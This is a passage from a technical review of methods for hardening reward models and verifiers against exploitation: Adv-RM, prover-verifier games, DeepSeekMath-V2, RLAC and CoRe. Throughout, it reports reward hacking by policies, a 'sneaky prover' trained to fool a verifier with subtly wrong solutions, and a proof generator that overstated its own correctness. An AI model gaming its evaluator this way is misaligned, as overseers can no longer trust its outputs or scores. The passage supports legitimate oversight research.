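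On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels and judged the results. The gain was similar when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, did both jobs.

Much of the improvement may have come from measuring the KL penalty at each stage from the latest policy instead of the original one, a change Ackermann and colleagues made alongside reweighting. In a separate set of single runs, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the penalty's reference point alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain appeared without any reweighting. Reweighting also cannot reveal a new kind of mistake if none of the labelled answers contains it. Ackermann and colleagues did not compare their method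 with collecting fresh human labels, which they describe as costly and slow.

Simply collecting a larger set of labels at the start brings rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Suppose p is 1%. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain is 4.17σ, and doubling the comparisons raises it only to 4.33σ. Allowing a KL divergence above about 9 would barely raise either limit, because the labels can't support a larger gain.

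Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best true reward, while one based on √M explained 80%. A curve based on log M fit almost as well as the best one, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowdown.

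The limit assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it doesn't cover labelling a policy's newest answers or searching for answers that the reward model overrates. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much more a well-chosen comparison could achieve.

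## Reward models trained against a policy that attacks them

In ordinary training, a policy finds its reward model's errors by chance, and engineers may notice only after the policy's answers have become worse. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate policy to look for these errors, then used its answers to retrain the reward model. The attacking policy is the generator, and the reward model it attacks, called the target below, is the evaluator.

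Adv-RM, a method from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, needs no new human labels. A 2016 proposal for reward functions that act as agents relied on people to find where the reward model was wrong, which would have been expensive.

### How the attack works

Good answers also get high scores, so a high score alone doesn't reveal an error. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model as a substitute for human judgement. The attacking policy looks for answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores low. For answer y to prompt x, its reward is:

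R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, so an attack has to score better than an ordinary answer. The constant C is a large penalty for answers that don't. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

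A simpler reward would be the difference between the two scores. But two reward models can differ widely on an answer that both consider good. In this example with invented scores, T is 0, λ is 10 and C is 25:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Difference | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good according to both | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Good only according to the target | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
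| Poor according to both | −1 | −3 | 2 | −26 |

The simple difference would favour the first answer, whereas Adv-RM's reward favours the second.

Adv-RM then filters the answers the policy wrote during training. It keeps an answer if the target scores it above T(x) and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If R₁ − λR₂ follows a normal distribution over the starting model's answers, at most about one in 40 of those answers would pass.

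Each remaining answer becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary one to the same prompt, taken from those the target scores above average. The target scores the rejected answer higher, and a reward model learns most from pairs that contradict its current scores.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then attacked the new model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

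To test each part of the attack, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, much as Gao and colleagues had done to measure overoptimisation. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average and the larger model scored it far below average:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weight on both reward models | 16.4% |
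| Without the threshold T(x) | 0% |

The formula suggests why the threshold matters so much. Without it, an answer that both models score at −5 would earn −5 + 50 = 45, even though it exposes no error in the target.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The attacking policy began as an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than any of its targets. For each attack, judges compared the policy's answer with an ordinary one that the target had scored lower. The table shows how often they preferred the ordinary answer, which confirms the attack:

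| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four people judged about 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced each answer. With so few pairs, the lower two figures could easily be off by five points. The two language-model judges mostly agreed with the human judges, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges too. This judge and target are both Llama models, so they may share some errors.

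Many of the successful answers were obviously poor. Some repeated the prompt, some had nonsense in the middle of a long text, and some had no punctuation. Each of these flaws worked against a different target, and attacks on one target seldom worked on another.

Ordinary training rarely produced such answers. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model for three times as long as was useful, human judges confirmed only 18% to 24% of its answers as successful attacks. In the synthetic test, its answers were often still good but had quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore shows that large errors exist in reward models, but not how often an ordinary policy would find them.

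### Longer training at three times the cost

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter reward model, originally trained on human comparisons, kept an ordinary policy better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps. In the synthetic test, the policy's peak quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards. An engineer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But finding the peak requires a reliable measure of quality, and the reward model isn't one once the policy is exploiting it.

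Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains an attacking policy and a new reward model, which adds another 224 GPU-hours. Two rounds bring the total to 672, three times the compute of ordinary training.

Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfit to a few kinds of bad answer. A third round of adversarial training brought almost no further improvement.

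The attack failed after two rounds, but this is weak evidence that the reward model had become robust, because Bukharin and colleagues tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training. KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, and still lost to the next variation of the attack.

### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

Adv-RM labels an answer as worse because two reward models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption with two reward models trained on the same data in different orders, again using the larger reward model to measure quality. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05) among the starting model's ordinary answers. Among the attacking policy's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer.

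This is probably because any two separately trained models differ slightly on every answer, mostly by chance. Chance is less likely to explain large differences. The target's scores were similar for both sets of answers, so the larger disagreements came mainly from the second model giving lower scores, often correctly.

Some engineers subtract the reward models' disagreement from the reward during ordinary training, to discourage answers the models may have misjudged. These correlations suggest that this mostly adds noise until the policy starts producing unusual answers. Disagreement is also an unreliable way to choose which outputs people should label, as Christiano and colleagues found with clips of behaviour. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study of language reward models in which choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at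 random.

### Errors that both reward models share

Even large disagreements expose only some errors:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | High | Low | Adv-RM finds it and labels it correctly |
| Good | High | Low | Adv-RM finds it but labels it as worse |
| Poor | High | High | Adv-RM misses it |
| Good | Low | High or low | Adv-RM misses it |

The case in the second row probably occurs in practice. Human judges did not confirm 17% of the attacks on one leading reward model and 21% of those on another. In some of these pairs the two answers may have been equally good, but in others the attacking policy's answer may have been better, and training on those would teach the reward model a mistake.

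The third row is a more serious problem, because reward models often make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of five reward models and used each group's combined score as the reward. In some groups, the models differed only in the random choices made while training on human comparisons. In others, the models were also pretrained separately. The separately pretrained groups were more useful. When choosing the best of several summaries, they picked one that beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other groups and 85.3% for a single reward model.

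But policies exploited both kinds of group. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against a group of separately built reward models, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long. All five models rewarded these changes, so comparing their scores would not have revealed a problem.

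Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to give different scores to borderline cases that resemble their training data. Far from that data, they can all make the same error by extrapolating the same pattern. Training moves a policy steadily away from the original data, towards outputs for which agreement among the reward models is the weakest evidence that their scores are correct.

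Afrin and Shihab prove that adding more reward models can't fully solve this. They treat each model's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose two models both give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and both models may overrate it by 5. The scores are the same in either case, so distinguishing between them requires information about quality beyond the scores.

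They also calculate how much extra reward models are worth when their errors are correlated. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as this number of independent models would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The models may be worth somewhat more than this, because the tests estimated quality with another learned model, and any error in that estimate looks like an error shared by all the reward models.

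A separate comparison also suggests that shared errors limit Adv-RM. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often an 8-billion-parameter policy gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. The rate was 34% before training against a reward model, 68% after ordinary training and 48% with Adv-RM. It was 36% with their own method, which trains a classifier on the reward model's internal activity to detect exploitation. They attribute the gap between the two methods to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. Their method also used outside information, since they checked the classifier's examples of good answers against separate measures of quality.

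### Training on edits that should not raise the score

An attack can also get its label from the way it is made. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered answers in ways that shouldn't improve them, such as adding typos or an unrelated sentence. They then penalised the reward model whenever the altered answer scored higher:

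penalty = w × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

Here r is the reward model's score and w sets the penalty's strength. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered answer scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered answer scores lower, there is no penalty. This method doesn't compare reward models, so it can correct an error that all of them share if one of the edits exposes it. Tamber and colleagues applied the same rule to programs that rank search results, where an irrelevant page shouldn't outrank a relevant one.

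Their strongest reward model combined four kinds of training. Three used altered text: typos and simple word changes, word swaps chosen by calculating which would raise the score most, and inserted sentences. The fourth slightly shifted the numbers that represent words inside the model, in the direction that most increased its errors.

To test a 3-billion-parameter reward model, they used 100 prompts, each with one preferred answer and three rejected ones, all of which the model initially ranked correctly. An attacking program then edited each rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. It tried 256 edits at each step and gave up after 512 steps. The test with inserted sentences was different, and counted how often an unrelated sentence raised the preferred answer's score. The table shows success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets and failed attacks counted as 512:

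| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word changes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Swaps calculated to raise the score | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps that fit the surrounding text | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training made the first two attacks much harder, although they still succeeded most of the time. It helped far less against the third, in which another language model suggested plausible replacement words. This was the only attack in the table left out of the combined training, so some of the robustness was specific to the attacks used in training.

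How robust a model appears also depends on how many edits the attacker tries. In a test on a search program, adversarial training seemed much more effective when the attacker tried fewer. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Among three reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to attack than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

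The added robustness carried over to policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers. The policy trained with the adversarially trained reward model won about 46% of the comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest ties. It also stayed closer to its starting point. The gain is modest, and it was measured by a language model that may make some of the same errors as the reward models.

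### Little change in ordinary accuracy

If adversarial training teaches a reward model more about what people prefer, the model should also predict ordinary human choices better. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) provides another test of this with REFORM, a method that can find both good answers that the reward model scores low and poor answers that it scores high.

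REFORM uses two language models, one trained to write preferred answers and the other trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed. As the first model writes, REFORM picks the likely next words that the reward model scores lowest, which should produce a good answer with an unfairly low score. With the second model, it picks the likely words that score highest, which should produce a bad answer with an unfairly high score. Each answer is labeled according to which model wrote it, so the labels come from the original human comparisons. Retraining on these answers made the reward model more resistant, on average, to padding, repetition and misspelling.

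None of the three methods changed ordinary accuracy much:

| Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| REFORM | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| REFORM | BeaverTails safety comparisons | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Combined training (Tamber and colleagues) | Average of two preference tests | 63.3% | 62.9% |

REFORM's small declines could be due to chance, because each test used only 512 pairs. Adv-RM improved overall. Its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult conversations and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on easier conversations and very slightly on safety.

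Tamber and colleagues also trained a reward model with stronger adversarial penalties. It predicted held-out preferences slightly less well than the ordinary reward model but trained better policies. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving fewer errors for the policy to exploit, rather than from predicting human preferences more accurately.

Suppose a reward model wrongly scores careless answers above careful ones, and also scores nonsense highly. Adv-RM can find the nonsense and pair it with an ordinary answer that the reward model already scores well, which may be a careless one. That pair trains the reward model to score a careless answer above nonsense, but it contains no information about whether people would prefer a careful answer to a careless one.

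## Verifiers trained against the proofs and answers they check

A verifier is an evaluator that judges whether an answer is correct. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check whether the verifier accepted a wrong solution, which gives a reliable label for the next round of training. Without such a check, Adv-RM had to use disagreement with a second reward model to infer which answers its reward model had misjudged.

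A verifier is worth training even when an answer key exists. The key covers only the training problems, and often gives only their final answers. A good verifier could check solutions to new problems and catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good proof system is complete, meaning the verifier accepts correct proofs, and sound, meaning no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers have used such games mainly to train models whose outputs are easier to check.

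Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played this game at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of its size, measured by the computation used to pretrain it. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each round had three steps:

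1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from every earlier round. The loss was the one used for human comparisons, but the answer key supplied the labels.
2. The prover trained in both roles while the verifier stayed fixed.
3. The prover's new solutions joined the verifier's training data. Both models then went back to their starting weights for the next round.

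The prover's reward for a solution depended on how the verifier's score compared with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem:

| Verifier's score | Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above average | Correct | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 above average | Wrong | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average or below | Either | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. A helpful prover loses 0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. Under that reward, the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could probably learn to recognise the styles instead of finding mistakes.

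The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but wrote that 5 × 9 was 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and so got 75 for the father. The arithmetic was right, so a verifier had to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

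To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted how many steps each needed to find an exploit. Attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

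Training ran into problems when the verifier was too small or too large. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have fixed both problems.

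### Whether people can check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, and used the small verifier as a stand-in for human checkers. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements.

Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily trained ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written solutions. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the starting model.

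In a pilot study, ten people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, although their accuracy stayed fairly high. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue might explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made them better.

Another experiment suggests that the helpful and sneaky roles matter. Kirchner and colleagues gave a prover no role and rewarded it only for the verifier's score, then labelled its solutions with the answer key to train the next verifier. This is ordinary reward hacking followed by retraining. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. Those judgements came from the same flawed pilot, so they are weak evidence that a more robust evaluator doesn't necessarily lead to clearer answers.

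### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and that of the prover trained for correctness alone at about 80%.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and is rewarded for keeping the same answer. If the solver is wrong, a good translation should make the mistake easier to find. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for a wrong one.

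They used much smaller models than OpenAI did, with a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier:

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Trained in a prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it removed almost all of the tax. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score.

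### DeepSeekMath-V2 and written proofs

An answer key is little use for checking a proof, because the reasoning matters most. Lean can check proofs written in its formal language, as in the self-play described earlier, but most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for ordinary-language proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score, s. Its reward for predicting s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|.

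This reward had a loophole. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earned full marks even if it had invented the faults on its list. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to score the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The verifier's reward became:

(1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's score

If the verifier predicts the right score but the meta-verifier rates its criticisms 0.5, its reward is now only 0.5. The average rating of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier produced those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

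The proof generator then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and an assessment of that proof, and earned:

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × assessment's score

The assessment's score was calculated like the verifier's reward, but with the verifier's verdict in place of the expert's. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 if the generator accurately explained the flaw, and nothing if it claimed the proof was correct. Without this training, the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes.

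As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and Shao and colleagues next trained the verifier on proofs it might misjudge. At first, experts labelled these proofs with the help of possible faults that the verifier had flagged. The team later automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported faults, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded.

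| Stage | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Training the first verifier | Experts score proofs |
| Training the meta-verifier | Experts score the verifier's criticisms |
| Early rounds of retraining | Experts, with the verifier's suggestions |
| Last two rounds | Verifier and meta-verifier |
| Final contest results | Experts |

A weak verifier can produce better labels by analysing each proof many times. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain mistake, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But analyses by the same model can share errors, as groups of reward models do, so a proof with a mistake that every analysis misses enters the training data labelled as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure for the agreement.

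The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. For these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grades. However, Shao and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a verifier whose training had stopped, so the scores don't show how much retraining the verifier contributed.

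### Corrupting one step at a time

A verifier can also judge each step of a solution separately, in which case it is called a process reward model. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to take a correct step from a reference solution and put a mistake in it. The generator and the reward model both had 8 billion parameters and earned these rewards:

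| Altered step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows stop the generator from fooling the reward model with steps that aren't wrong. A program identified wrong steps by comparing them with the reference solution. It first checked that the altered step was similar to the original but not identical, then looked for differences in the algebra, numbers or units. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps from the reference solutions. The rest came from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model would still detect the kinds of errors that earlier versions produced.

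In one problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chance of success correctly for each of two cases, but averaged the two with equal weight even though one case was twice as likely as the other. This gave 1/4 instead of 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide other models through maths problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival process reward model, but the gains calculated from their individual scores average only about 2.3 points across four models and five tests. The gain was about 5 points on a set of olympiad problems, but the new reward model did slightly worse than its rival on the test most like the training data. A version of Adv-RM adapted to judge steps did much worse than both.

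The reward model also worked as a training reward. Training a 12-billion-parameter model with both the reward model and a reward for correct final answers raised its score on a standard maths test from 76.8% to 86.8%. Training with the final-answer reward alone raised it to 80.0%.

The reward model still missed a recurring mistake, the use of a theorem where it doesn't apply. In one case, it accepted a solution that used a test for alternating series on a series whose signs didn't alternate from one term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such mistakes, so the reward model got little training on them.

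### Checking only the likeliest fault

Some answers would need too many checks to do them all. A biography may contain dozens of facts, and a program may fail on any of countless inputs. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to identify one likely fault in each answer, and an outside validator then checked whether the fault was real. If it was, the critic received a reward of 1 and the generator received 0. Otherwise, the rewards were reversed.

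The method relies on the fact that an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always find that requirement, so a single check would be enough. Even an imperfect critic can save a lot of checking, because random checks often miss mistakes. If 3 of the 30 facts in a biography are wrong, checking one at random finds a mistake only 10% of the time.

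For biographies, the validator was FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues also used it to measure the share of correct facts in biographies of people not included in training. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences:

| Method | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3% | None |
| Fixed reward model | 72.3% | None |
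| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 88.9% | 76,800 |

In programming, the critic proposed test cases. Training on 2,000 problems raised one model's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. The best rival method used about 22,000 problems and reached 52.3 and 55.9. The gains in final ability were small, but they required far less data.

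Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real mistake fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. In biographies by a smaller model, 82.5% of facts were correct with the frozen critic, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning, partly because the generator said less. It wrote an average of 17.8 correct facts per biography with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning and 19.6 before any training.

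The validator mattered more than the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% it had before training.

### Questions of taste and values

All four methods start with a way to check whether an answer is right: an answer key, expert scores, reference solutions or an outside validator. Questions of taste and values have no such check, but there are reasons to think the methods might still help.

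Clear writing may carry over from one subject to another. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people check solutions, and they expect that training on many subjects with known answers could improve legibility in subjects without them. OpenAI considers the method relevant to aligning future systems with human values when people can't supervise them directly. The experiment used a single set of maths problems, so both are still hopes.

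Many open-ended tasks also have parts that someone can check. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to story writing. A critic might point out that a character who died in the second chapter speaks in the fifth, and a reader could easily confirm it. DeepSeekMath-V2 also relied on the fact that checking a criticism is easier than finding a fault, which is probably true for many criticisms of essays and stories too.

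The main objection is that writing can have no faults and still not be good. RLAC counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement. This makes sense for a program, but it would rank a dull story without mistakes above a wonderful one with a small inconsistency. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels have the same limitation. A proof with no gaps is correct, so a long search that finds none is good evidence that the proof works. But a long search through an essay will nearly always find something to object to, and someone still has to decide how much each objection matters.

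The sneaky prover also needs a wrong answer to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues would like to extend their game to human preferences, and they could do so by treating the reply most people chose as correct and the other as wrong. Human labels would then be the only outside check. If people split 60 to 40 between two replies, the game would train the verifier to reject arguments that 40% of people have good reason to find persuasive. If people chose a reply only because it sounded right, the helpful prover would learn to defend it.

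Noisy labels alone don't rule out this approach. Random verdicts ruined RLAC's training, but they contained no information, whereas human preferences contain a good deal. RLAC also improved programming performance even though some of the test cases in its training data were faulty. None of these experiments measured how much disagreement between people such a game could tolerate. The evidence so far is much stronger that these methods would help with the checkable parts of open-ended writing than that they would teach a verifier which of two sound answers people prefer.

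## Judges retrained during learning without new human labels

Several groups have retrained a reward model or other judge for advice, stories and videos, which have no answer key and are expensive for people to relabel. They train the judge on pairs of outputs and assume in advance which output in each pair is better. How well the judge learns human preferences therefore depends on whether people would choose the same winners.

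### A stronger model's answer as the winner

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, first released in 2023, had a language model and its reward model take turns learning:

1. The policy answers about 20,000 prompts. The reward model learns to score a "golden" answer to each prompt above the policy's answer.
2. The reward model stays fixed while the policy learns to earn higher scores from it.

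The golden answers were supposed to come from people, but that would have cost too much, so GPT-4 wrote them. Nobody has to compare the two answers, because the golden one always counts as better. The reward model also keeps training on an older set of human comparisons, and its loss combines the two kinds of pair:

−log σ(r(golden) − r(policy's)) − w log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and w sets how much the human comparisons count.

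The first term trains a discriminator. It rewards the model for recognising GPT-4's answers by any feature that gives them away, whether or not people care about that feature. Researchers who work with images and video call this property realness, meaning resemblance to the reference examples. The second term concerns quality, meaning which of two answers people prefer. Cheng and colleagues tested reward models trained with and without each term on human comparisons they had not seen:

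| Reward model's training data | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 63.0% |
| Human comparisons, with further training | 63.5% |
| GPT-4's answers against the policy's | 56.6% |
| Both kinds of pair | 66.7% |
| Both kinds of pair, third round | 67.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so learning realness alone taught the reward model little about quality and left it too inaccurate to train a policy. Adding those pairs to the human comparisons helped, probably because GPT-4's answers were usually better than those of a 7-billion-parameter policy in ways people also notice. This benefit should shrink as the policy catches up with GPT-4.

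Retraining the reward model improved the policies modestly. With the most effective of three training methods, the policy's answers beat the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 69% when the reward model stayed fixed. With the least effective method, the rates were 36.4% and 35.8%. Starting each round with a fresh reward model also mattered. A reward model carried over from earlier rounds agreed with people only 64.2% of the time by the third round, and the policy trained on it did not improve.

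### CoRe and the videos that stopped moving

A video diffusion model removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the video, and turning that version into viewable frames is slow. Some engineers therefore use a reward model that scores the compressed, half-finished video directly, but small changes that no viewer would notice can raise the score.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video model against a fixed reward model of this kind. VBench, a set of automatic video tests, measured the results:

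| Training step | Reward model's score | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Subject consistency rose because the generator was learning to make still videos, in which the subject looks the same in every frame. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 on average and real ones at 0.55. This run also included ordinary training on real videos, which slowed the damage. Without it, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

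Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, updates the reward model up to ten times before each update to the generator, using newly generated videos every time. They argue that comparing only real and generated videos would teach the reward model realness, because it could rely on traces of the generation process that viewers can't see. They therefore add real videos labelled as poor, for example because the motion is unstable. The loss has three kinds of video in it:

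−log σ(r(good real) − r(generated)) − 0.5 log σ(r(good real) − r(poor real))

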